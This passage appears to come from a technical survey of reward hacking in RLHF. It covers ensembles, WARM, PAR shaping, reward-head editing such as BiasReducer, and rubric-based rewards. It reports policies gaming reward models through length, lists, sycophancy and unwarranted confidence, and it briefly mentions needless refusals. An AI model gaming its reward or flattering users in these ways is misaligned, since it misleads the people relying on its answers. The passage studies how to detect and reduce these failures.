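Afrin and Shihab prove that a bias shared by all the models cannot be detected from their scores alone, because the scores would be the same if the models were rewarding quality instead of the bias. Detecting a shared bias therefore requires outside evidence, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. Noise in that evidence looks the same as a shared error, so Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures of quality that work in different ways.

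They also bound how far best-of-N selection overstates quality. Leaving aside any constant that applies to all answers to a prompt, the expected overstatement is at most

√(2v · log N),

where v is the variance of the combined error. (The errors must not have heavy tails.) With N = 64, the bound is 2.88 for one model in the example, 2.08 for five and 1.82 for an unlimited number. It also keeps growing with N, however large the ensemble is.

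*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a more favorable result. It proves that if the learned reward is close to the true reward on the base model's responses, gains from training carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly averaging reduces the difference between the two rewards. By the decomposition above, though, averaging can only remove the part of that difference that comes from independent errors.

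### Ensembles against noisy labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three scoring rules in a simulation much like Miao's for InfoRM, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. They trained five small reward models on the gold model's labels, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

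With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when labels were noisy. Worst-case and variance-penalized scoring showed no reward hacking, but mean scoring did when labels were noisy.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO. The two conservative rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved toward responses that some of the models overrated.

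The gold model also graded the results, so the experiment, like InfoRM's, shows resistance to random mistakes but not to a bias in the labels.

### Pretraining seeds and shared biases

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data to study how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each model with five more seeds to get 25 reward models per task and size. A "fine-tuning ensemble" combines five reward models built on the same pretrained model, and a "pretraining ensemble" combines five built on different ones.

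The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs but often disagreed about new responses, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. Among the largest models, two with the same pretraining picked the same best summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two with different pretraining. Reward models that share their pretraining also share some of the errors that come from it, so s is larger and u is smaller in the formula.

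The table shows results with mean scoring, graded by a larger reward model. The first two columns give win rates against the SFT model for reward models with 3 billion parameters. The last column gives the larger model's score after PPO with a weak KL penalty and reward models with 220 million parameters.

| Reward used | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 | Assistant answers, PPO |
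|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.22 |

Under PPO the pretraining ensemble resisted reward hacking far better, but not completely. Doubling the KL coefficient raised its score to 1.75, so the weaker penalty had let the policy over-optimize the ensemble's reward. The grader was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and may share their errors. Evaluation with a PaLM 2 model not trained on those data showed more reward hacking. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered little here, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Conservative rules may help mainly when labels are as noisy as in Coste's simulation.

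Eisenstein's team then looked at what the policies wrote after training against pretraining ensembles:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

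The lists are the most worrying case. Chosen and rejected responses contained lists equally often, so the labels did not obviously favor them. Yet policies trained against three of the five reward models fell into the habit of writing lists, and so did the policy trained against the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the training data, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. Better annotation would not necessarily prevent this kind of shared bias.

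### WARM: averaging the weights

Running five reward models takes five times the memory and computation of running one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by combining the models into one. They fine-tune several reward models with slightly different settings, such as learning rates, and average each weight across them. This works because the models are all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so their weights stay close enough together. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model.

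That requirement rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments. Ramé's team restores a little diversity by starting the reward models from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run.

Weight averaging also gives rare features less weight than score averaging does. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that if a fraction p of the runs learn a feature, an ensemble gives it a weight proportional to p and WARM gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature learned in one run out of five is therefore scaled by 0.2 in the ensemble and by 0.04 in WARM. This means WARM should memorize fewer wrong labels, and it did in their experiments with 25% of the labels flipped.

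The same formula implies that averaging increases the relative weight of shared biases. If every run learns to reward length, length keeps its full weight of 1. If only half of the runs learn to check a certain kind of fact, the weight of that skill drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so length goes from counting twice as much as the skill to counting four times as much. Ramé and colleagues argue that mechanisms learned in every run are the ones that generalize. That is reasonable when the concern is noise, but every run also learns the length bias.

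On summarization, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that had labeled the training data also judged these comparisons, so they couldn't reveal a bias in the labels either. Reward hacking began later when ten models were averaged instead of six, but the policy's best result was no higher.

### Later tests of the same limit

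*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports the distinction between private and shared errors. Several language models judged a policy's solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and their combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. But the policy found tricks that worked on all the evaluators, and late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

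*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that WARM, InfoRM and RRM all gave biased responses higher rewards than unbiased ones. The bias grew under PPO with all three, much faster with WARM than with the other two. One would expect this if WARM preserves whatever every run learns, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

### Bounded reward shaping

Ensembles try to make extreme scores rarer. A developer can also leave the reward model alone and make extreme scores less profitable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR):

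shaped reward = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt from the SFT model. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's response beats the reference, so it always lies between 0 and 1. With several reference responses, PAR averages the probabilities.

A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95, and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997. The first point therefore adds 0.23, while the five points from 3 to 8 add only 0.05, regardless of how the policy gained them.

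PAR doesn't change which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so it wouldn't affect best-of-N selection. Small biases also fall on the steepest part of the curve. The length bonus of 0.54 from the RLCD example raises the shaped reward from 0.50 to 0.63, more than a quarter of the way to the maximum. PAR discourages a policy from taking a bias to extremes, but it leaves a clear incentive to write somewhat longer answers.

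Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. The table gives AlpacaEval results against the SFT model after one pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 4.1 times |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
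| WARM, five models | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

WARM did well in Fu's experiment even though it failed in *Alignment Tampering*. This may be because the main danger there was total collapse, which averaging can prevent if each run has different weaknesses. ODIN, which specifically targets length, produced the longest answers. Its quality score was presumably uncorrelated with length only on the responses it trained on.

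The collapse is partly due to the setup, which used a KL coefficient of only 0.005. In a separate test, Fu's team found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced reward hacking. On another dataset, unshaped PPO also collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B improved steadily with or without PAR. PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues think PAR works largely by stabilizing the critic, a network that predicts future reward during PPO, and GRPO has no critic. They report that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

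### Costs, and adding a targeted correction

| Method | Extra training | Extra cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining ensemble of five | Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs | Five models instead of one |
| Fine-tuning ensemble of five | Five fine-tuning runs | Five models instead of one |
| WARM | Several fine-tuning runs | None |
| PAR | None | Scores for at least one reference response per prompt |

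To save compute, the models in an ensemble can share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output heads on one language model and finds that this also counters reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a frozen model, worked better than separate heads. Heads that use the same features will tend to share any error in those features, so sharing parameters probably makes the ensemble less diverse.

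All of these methods can be combined with a targeted correction, because the two act on different errors. Lists and length, two of the habits that Eisenstein's ensembles failed to correct, are easy to count. A developer could subtract a fixed penalty for them once, from the ensemble's mean, because the penalty is the same for every member. A linear probe would need a separate direction for each member, since each has its own activations, but only one for WARM's merged model.

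A developer who combines PAR with a correction should correct the raw scores of both the response and the reference before applying the sigmoid. A penalty of 1 point is modest next to raw rewards that differ by several points, but it is as large as the whole range of a shaped reward. Fu and colleagues say PAR can be combined with corrections to the reward model, but they tested it only on its own.

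## Choosing corrections for each dataset, and restricting the reward to a rubric

A developer who adds a targeted correction to an ensemble still has to choose which bias to target. BiasReducer automates part of that choice. Its developers prepare corrections for seven attributes, and the method selects from them for each new dataset. Rubric-based rewards instead limit what a reward model can learn by making the reward depend only on scores for a written list of behaviors. This makes a bias that those scores can't express hard to learn, even if no one has identified it.

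### HARVE: editing the reward head

BiasReducer changes only the reward head, the row of weights w that turns a response's last activations h into a score. So does HARVE, an earlier method by three of the same authors. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, start from pairs that contain a good answer and a rewrite with one flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. They keep the pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed version and average the difference in activations. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction v for each type of flaw. With a single direction, the new head is

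w_new = w − α(w · v)v.

Multiplying by h gives a score of r − α(w · v)(v · h), the same formula as for the probe from Fein's group. Removing a direction from the weights therefore has the same effect as removing it from the activations, but editing the weights adds no computation to scoring. With several directions, HARVE removes the whole subspace they span.

The researchers tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, about two-thirds of them on law, policy and compliance. For each model, they targeted the three or four types of flaw in these professional fields that it handled worst. In their summary, they report average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted types and 2.4 points on RM-Bench. The averages calculated from their results for the eight models are higher, at 24.0 points on the targeted types and 5.3 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. About half of this RM-Bench gain comes from one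 model.

HARVE needs labeled examples of each flaw, and the resulting edit is the same for every dataset.

### BiasReducer: one edit for each attribute

BiasReducer covers length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on about 54,000 preference pairs from Skywork. The autoencoder takes as input the difference in activations between the chosen and rejected responses, and reserves one coordinate of its internal representation for each of these attributes.

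Two kinds of evidence tie a coordinate to its attribute. The length coordinate, for example, has to track the difference in word count between natural responses and move in the right direction when a rewrite lengthens or shortens a response. Hedging has no rewrites, so its coordinate relies on text measurements alone. An additional coordinate absorbs changes common to all rewrites, so that traces of the rewriting model are not mistaken for an attribute. The training pairs from Bharadwaj's and Kim's groups had no such safeguard.

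The next step turns each coordinate into an edit of the reward head. Let C be the covariance between the activations and the coordinate, which gives the direction in which activations tend to move as the attribute increases. The edited head is

w_new = w − λ · [(w · C)/(C · C)] · C.

The product w · C is the covariance between the reward and the coordinate. The edit changes it to (1 − λ)(w · C). Half of the association remains at λ = 0.5, and none remains at λ = 1. At λ = 1.5, the association is reversed, with half its original strength.

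To choose λ, BiasReducer tries 12 values between 0.125 and 2. It picks the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on about 13,000 held-out Skywork pairs by more than two points. The chosen λ may be larger than needed to remove the association between reward and the bias. For one Skywork model, the length edit used λ = 1.5 on one of the benchmarks, which reverses the association between reward and the length coordinate on the source data.

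The coordinates match their attributes only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.55 on held-out data, compared with 0.26 for a standard sparse autoencoder with coordinates matched to attributes after training. Using the covariance direction gave average gains of 6.0 to 15.7 points on the three benchmarks, while using the direction that the autoencoder itself associates with an attribute gave 0.4 to 0.6. One likely reason is that the covariance includes everything that tends to accompany an attribute, which makes the edit more powerful but less specific.

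### Choosing edits without preference labels

For a new dataset, BiasReducer needs the responses, their activations and the original rewards, but not the preference labels. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward covaries with each coordinate and, separately, by how much each edit would change the scores. The attribute with the lowest sum of ranks comes first. With three attributes and invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

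| Attribute | Covariance with reward | Average score change | Ranks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Confidence | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 and 3 | 5 |

The single-edit version, BiasReducer-S, would apply only the length edit. BiasReducer-M combines up to four edits and checks after each one that the total accuracy loss on the Skywork pairs stays within two points. The selection doesn't need much data. On one benchmark, using 100 response pairs per subset gave the same first choice as using the full data in 89% of trials.

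*BiasReducer* claims to work without a target bias "specified in advance" in the sense that nobody has to identify a dataset's length problem beforehand. However, length must already be on the list of attributes, with measurements and rewrites supplied for it. Jargon and vagueness, the two biases that Bharadwaj's group corrected most successfully, aren't on the list. If a reward model overrates vague answers, the method can only apply an edit for some other attribute, which may help if the two overlap.

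The ranking also doesn't show whether an attribute deserves its reward. If longer answers in a new dataset are better, a good reward model's scores will covary with length, and the length edit will move up the ranking. The only protection is the accuracy budget, which BiasReducer measures on the Skywork pairs, not on the new data.

### The comparison with RRM

The researchers tested five reward models on three benchmarks. The first is the set of hard comparisons in RM-Bench. The second, Arena-StyleConflict, contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred one response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The third, JudgeBiasBench, covers seven superficial attributes, including length, assertiveness and appeals to authority.

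They compared BiasReducer with two kinds of further training. One used RRM's method of pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, and the other used altered pairs for BiasReducer's own attributes. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Training on attribute pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
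| RRM | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer-S | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer-M | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

BiasReducer-M gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on the three benchmarks, while RRM gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6. RRM still scored higher on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models, with 77.3% against 75.6% on Skywork's Qwen3-1.7B model and 78.4% against 74.7% on GRM-8B. It also scored higher than the single-edit version on RM-Bench for the Qwen3 model.

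RM-Mistral-7B, which rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, accounts for part of the lead on Arena-StyleConflict. The other four reward models gained 13.5 points on average. More importantly, a reward model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on this benchmark, so a high score could reflect either a successful correction or an overcorrection. RM-Bench's hard comparisons have a similar problem because the right answer always has the plainer style. When Li's group raised the penalty in DIR, accuracy rose on the hard comparisons and fell on the easy ones. The BiasReducer paper reports no results for the easy comparisons. Its two-point budget makes a severe overcorrection on ordinary pairs less likely, but edits with λ above 1 make the missing results more concerning.

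The comparison also uses RRM differently from Liu et al., who trained a reward model from a language model on the enlarged dataset. Here the researchers fine-tuned reward models that were already trained. The results support BiasReducer for repairing an existing reward model, but they don't show whether the repaired model would beat one trained with RRM from the start.

Three of JudgeBiasBench's seven attributes (appeals to authority, sentiment and concreteness) have no direct counterpart among BiasReducer's attributes. Results on these three could have provided some evidence about biases outside the list, but the paper reports only an average over all seven, so it isn't clear whether the method helped with them.

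### How much the selection adds

Combining edits beat a single edit in 14 of the 15 combinations of reward model and benchmark. Most of the benefit came from the second edit. The average gains were 8.4, 17.7 and 6.4 points with at most two edits, and 8.4, 17.4 and 7.1 points with up to six.

To test whether choosing edits for each dataset helps, the researchers also tried a fixed edit, using the attribute that worked best on the Skywork validation pairs. The fair comparison is with BiasReducer-S, since both apply one edit.

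| Edit | RM-Bench, hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +6.6 | +10.1 | +1.0 |
| Selected for each dataset | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |

Selection made little difference on RM-Bench but added 5.6 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 5.0 on JudgeBiasBench. Each JudgeBiasBench subset tests a different bias, and BiasReducer chooses corrections separately for each. For GRM-3B, the fixed edit gained more than the combined version, with 7.9 points against 5.2 on RM-Bench and 13.4 against 7.4 on Arena-StyleConflict. Whether selection helps therefore depends on the reward model as well as the dataset.

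The selected attributes are also hard to interpret. For the Qwen3 reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench, a benchmark about length and Markdown, and the sycophancy edit raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Presumably the sycophancy direction includes some length or formatting. The edits may therefore correct more than the bias they are named after, which helps when biases overlap but makes it hard to know what a given edit has removed.

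When used against sycophancy, the edit can't treat agreement differently depending on whether the user is right, and a linear probe has the same limitation.

### Policies trained on the edited reward

*BiasReducer* is one of the few papers on reward-head editing to include reinforcement learning. The researchers trained two policies with GRPO, one with RM-Mistral-7B's original head and one with the combined edits. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the quality of answers to 100 new prompts from 1 to 10, and separately marked answers that were needlessly long or sycophantic.

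| Policy | Reward | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before GRPO | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before GRPO | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Verbosity fell substantially for both policies, and quality didn't suffer. Sycophantic answers also fell, from 8 to 4 for one policy and from 11 to 3 for the other, but these numbers are very small. RM-Mistral-7B gained the most from editing of any reward model on all but one of the benchmarks, so other reward models might show smaller effects.

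Best-of-N selection gave similar results. With 256 candidates from Qwen3-4B, the combined edits shortened the selected answers from 265 words to 228 and left quality unchanged.

The appendix shows that Claude Sonnet 5 also marked unsupported confidence, meaning conclusions stated more firmly than the evidence in the answer allowed, but the paper gives no figures for it for either GRPO or best-of-N. Those figures matter because a policy that learns to write shorter answers could do so by dropping caveats, and reward models don't reliably penalize that. In Liu and colleagues' tests for HARVE, one reward model scored an answer with its caveats higher than a version without them in only 21% of pairs.

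### A reward made of rubric scores

BiasReducer removes parts of a finished reward model, whereas a rubric-based reward uses only a list of behaviors from the start. The idea comes from *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which studied decisions such as hiring and admissions. Past evaluations of candidates can be biased, and a model trained on them with unrestricted access to the data can reproduce the bias. The paper instead limited the model to features based on criteria written by experts, which reduced disparities between groups and improved the quality of the candidates selected.

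*From Constitutions to Control*, by a team that includes all three of them, applies this to language models. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items, each with a definition and a scoring scale. They used 89 of them, mostly those whose scores varied enough in their experiments to be informative. The reward is a weighted sum,

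r(x, y) = β₁ · score₁(x, y) + … + β₈₉ · score₈₉(x, y).

The language model being trained supplies the scores. It also ranks several candidate responses to each prompt after reading the constitution. Fitting a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings, to these rankings gives the weights. Plackett-Luce makes each response's probability of coming first proportional to exp(r), then does the same for second place among the remaining responses, and so on.

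To train a policy, the researchers compute the reward of every candidate, keep the one with the highest reward for each prompt and fine-tune the language model on those. They run the experiments with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

Two responses with the same 89 scores get the same reward, whatever their preference labels are. An ordinary reward model can give them different rewards. Crome also uses a rubric, but only to create training pairs, so its reward model can still learn any pattern in the text.

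This method takes much more computation than editing the reward head, because each response needs 89 separate judgments. The Gemma experiments alone required about 2.35 million judgments.

### A gender bias that the rubric can't express

Each question in the discrimination experiment is about which of two jobs suits a person better. Women make up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Each description of a person appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's.

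One rubric item measures whether knowing the person's gender changes the recommendation. The grader removes the name and pronouns, asks the model again and compares the two answers. Suppose the model recommends work as an electrician when it doesn't know the gender. Switching to dental hygienist would get the same score for Sarah as for David, because the recommendation changes by the same amount. A single weight on this item therefore can't reproduce labels biased toward stereotypes, which would favor the switch for Sarah and penalize it for David.

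To test this, the researchers altered the preference labels. Where a label went against the stereotype, they reversed it with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1, so at q = 1 every label favored the stereotypical job. They fitted rubric-based rewards and five ordinary reward models to the altered labels, then trained policies on each reward's selections.

As q increased, the share of stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with the ordinary reward models but changed little with the rubric-based rewards. The same pattern appeared when the trained policies recommended films, a task absent from the fine-tuning data, and it held for all three language models. The rubric-based reward required no information about which gender the labels favored in which job, so to that extent the protection is bias-agnostic.

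An important weakness of the comparison is that the reward models were trained on different data. The researchers fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on 400 hiring pairs, all subject to the label changes. They fitted the rubric-based reward to 200 of those pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from their other experiments, on politics, harmful requests and sycophancy. Some of the rubric-based reward's stability may therefore come from the unaltered data diluting the bias. Training an ordinary reward model on the same mixture would have shown how much the rubric itself contributes.

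Restricting the reward to a rubric doesn't fully protect against biased labels, even in principle. If stereotypical recommendations also score higher on an item such as clarity, biased labels can raise the weight on clarity and indirectly favor those recommendations.

### A penalty on sycophancy

Sycophancy needs the opposite approach because the rubric names it and gives it a weight. The fitted weight was negative for GPT-OSS and close to zero for Qwen, but positive for Gemma despite the constitution. A developer can see the wrong sign in the fitted reward and change it, which is impossible with an ordinary reward model.

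The researchers score sycophancy with the same kind of comparison as discrimination. The grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer and checks whether the original moved toward what the user wanted to hear. A second item, performative independence, covers movement in the opposite direction. The new reward subtracts both:

new reward = r − β · s · (sycophancy + performative independence),

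where s is the standard deviation of the original reward among the candidates.

Penalizing both directions guards against overcorrection, which Fein's probe could not avoid. Suppose a model knows the capital of Australia and answers Canberra when asked neutrally. If it then agrees with a user who says Sydney, it is penalized for changing its answer. Agreeing with a user who says Canberra incurs no penalty. The method would fail if the model didn't know the answer, because accepting a correct suggestion would then look like sycophancy. This is an inference from the scoring rule, since the experiment didn't use such questions.

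It instead asked for a rating from 1 to 5 of the same text, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The researchers trained on poems and mathematical solutions and kept arguments for testing. As β increased, the difference between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three language models, on arguments as well as on poems and solutions. With strong penalties, the difference was smaller than for every existing model they compared. Some difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave a more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

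The paper also tests sign constraints, which require a weight of at least zero for every desirable behavior and at most zero for every undesirable one. The two items on political argument have no constraint. The size of each weight still depends on the preference data, but the reward can't favor an undesirable behavior or penalize a desirable one. For Gemma, a constraint would stop the reward from favoring sycophancy but wouldn't guarantee a penalty, since the weight could be zero. The constrained reward gave similar results in the sycophancy experiment. In the gender experiment, the rubric-based rewards stayed stable with and without constraints, so the constraints don't explain why the altered labels had little effect on them.

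### What a rubric leaves out

A policy can still exploit whatever the list omits. The experiments in *From Constitutions to Control* gave policies little chance to do so, because the reward was used only to choose among existing candidates. The paper acknowledges that training on a policy's own new responses might lead to reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did train this way, using GRPO with medical and scientific rubrics. One language model checked the policy's answers against the rubric during training, and three stronger models checked those judgments afterwards. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, they rejected 15% to 21%, with no upward trend. Typical errors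 included giving full credit when an answer met only half of a requirement and crediting a claim that the answer never stated.

A better checker didn't solve the problem of omissions. With GPT-OSS-120B, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because many rubric items reward an answer for mentioning something, which encourages longer answers packed with claims, though their evidence is correlational. If they are right, a rubric can reintroduce length bias even when none of its items are about length.

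Another weakness comes from adding up the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can make up for missing a critical requirement by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct diagnosis and 2 points for each of five minor details. An answer with the wrong diagnosis and all five details gets 10 of 15 points, while one with the right diagnosis and two details gets 9. One setting in the sycophancy experiment avoids this problem for sycophancy alone, by first keeping only the candidates with the lowest sycophancy scores and then comparing them on everything else.

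The model that assigns the scores can also be biased. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in such a judge and reliably reproduced reward hacking. A bias may therefore affect the reward even if the rubric doesn't list it. For example, if the judge gives longer answers higher marks for accuracy, length affects the reward through the accuracy item.

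Researchers have begun to work on these defects. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric before reinforcement learning begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy doesn't optimize against a fixed list. Dropout may make individual items harder to exploit, but it can't add a requirement missing from the rubric.

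## When removing one bias strengthens another

Once a correction removes the reward for length, training pushes the policy toward whatever else the reward model overrates. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrate it with a simple correction, a fixed penalty per token.

### A length penalty under GRPO

Lamparth's team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward model was the Skywork model based on Llama 8B that Fein's team had also tested. The penalty subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response, and the team ran four random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

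Each policy then answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and gave the probability that its answer was right. The team also measured multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU. To test for sycophancy, they had a simulated user challenge the policy's answers and counted how often the policy changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
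| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At λ = 8, the stronger penalty, the policy wrote shorter responses, claimed more confidence and was wrong more often, all by statistically significant margins. At λ = 4, the shortening was significant, but the other changes were borderline. Sycophancy did not change significantly at either setting, but the starting model already gave up 65% of its correct answers, which left little room for an increase.

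GRPO without the length penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes in the penalized runs. The proposed explanation is that hedges and caveats add tokens. This reward model already penalized hedging in Fein's tests, so the policy had little reason to keep hedges once the length penalty reduced their reward further.

The evidence that the penalty made the policy worse is stronger than the evidence that it replaced a length bias with a confidence bias. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and higher confidence for only 4. A policy that became worse at answering factual questions but kept stating about the same confidence would produce similar results. Lamparth and colleagues expect the reward model's scores to rise with stated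 confidence among the policy's own responses, but they did not test this. They also did not check whether the penalized policies refused to answer more often.

Stable MMLU accuracy is also inconclusive. The team takes it as a sign that the model kept its general ability, but an MMLU answer is a single letter, so the benchmark doesn't measure how shortening affects longer answers.

The strength of the penalty matters too. GRPO without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because training capped them at 256. Linear interpolation between the first two settings suggests that λ ≈ 3 would have kept the average at its original 192 tokens. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which shortened responses far below that average. Developers who choose a penalty by hand could easily set it too high, but the experiment doesn't show that a penalty just large enough to cancel the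 growth in length would do similar harm.

Four seeds also leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and no independent replication seems to have been published.

Lamparth and colleagues report that in 2025 Miao and colleagues trained three other language models using PPO with a fixed length penalty. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was needless refusals, though the evidence for these refusals consisted of examples. BiasReducer's policies, by contrast, became both less verbose and less sycophantic, but its paper gives no figures for unsupported confidence.

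### How confidence can rise when its reward stays the same

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and confidence each vary with variance 1 among the starting policy's responses, follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of −0.5. Longer responses therefore tend to be less confident. Suppose also that the reward model gives one point per unit of each attribute, and that the KL coefficient β is 1. The optimal policy's averages then move by

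shift = covariance matrix × reward weights / β.

With weights of (1, 1), the calculation is

- length: 1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5
- confidence: (−0.5) × 1 + 1 × 1 = 0.5.

A correction now sets the weight on length to zero, leaving weights of (0, 1). Length shifts by −0.5 and confidence by 1. Confidence shifts twice as far as before, although its weight is unchanged. The reward for length had limited the increase in confidence, because the longer responses it favored were also less confident.

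Average length also falls below its starting level, even though the corrected reward doesn't depend on length. Confident responses tend to be short, so rewarding confidence also shortens responses. To keep average length where it started, a developer would have to leave a weight of 0.5 on length, which gives a shift of 0 in length and 0.75 in confidence.

Whether correcting length strengthens or weakens the exploitation of confidence depends on the sign of the correlation between length and confidence. If longer responses were more confident, with a correlation of +0.5, the correction would reduce the shift in length from 1.5 to 0.5 and the shift in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

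A negative correlation between length and confidence is plausible, because language models can write longer answers when they are unsure. For sycophancy, the team analyzed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were shorter. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster had no reliable association with response length. If endorsing responses are generally shorter, a length penalty could encourage endorsement. The pushback test in the GRPO experiment would not detect this, because it measures whether a policy abandons a correct answer.

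Quality behaves like confidence in this model. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.3 among the starting policy's responses, removing the weight on length lowers average quality by 0.3. Rewarding length had incidentally favored better responses, and nothing in the corrected reward replaces that effect.

### Five outcomes of a correction

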